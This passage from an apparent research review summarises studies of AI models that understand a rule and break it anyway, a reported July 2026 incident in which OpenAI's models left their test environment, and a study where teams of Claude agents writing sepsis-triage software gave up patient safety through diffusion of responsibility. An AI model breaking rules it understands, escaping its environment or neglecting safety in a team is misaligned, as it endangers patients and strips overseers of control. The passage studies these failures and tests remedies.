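Comparisons within an experiment are more reliable than the rates themselves, because researchers can keep the task the same and change only the wording or the pressure. But even these comparisons depend on the setting. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, models broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing results for a journal but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, though the analysis was almost the same. AI models also scored the runs, and no person verified the scores.

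Claude Opus 4.7 had no failures in 80 runs, but these covered only 40 scenarios, each in two versions. Li and colleagues calculate that its true failure rate across similar scenarios could still be as high as 8.8%. The experiments do show that many models can read a rule, understand it and break it anyway. This also happened in an unplanned incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models left their test environment, so the danger is not confined to fictional office scenarios.

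### Responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide large jobs among several agents, each with its own task. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of copies of the same Claude model. In one job, the agents had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so it had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445.

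The teams, each with a manager and eight programmers, usually gave up more safety than a single agent did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases that the software caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it. With the weaker Sonnet 4.6, the difference was about one point. On a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap between teams and single agents of the five models, at three points.

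Much of the difference on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient data and less likely to fix dangers they found. Each agent mostly stayed within its narrow task, which is usually the purpose of a scope limit, but here it left nobody responsible for the safety of the software as a whole.

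Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies. Group chats, mutual review, and telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the software, raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points across the models. A safety document written by the manager raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32, more than the 24-point advantage of a single agent.

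The combination was also the most reliable remedy for the news recommender, though it only partly closed the gap for one model. In tests with Claude Opus 4.1, it was again the most effective remedy when teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. The study covered only Claude models, so teams built on other companies' models may behave differently. A safety lead also needs much wider access than the other agents, so a mistake by the lead or a successful attack on it could do more damage.
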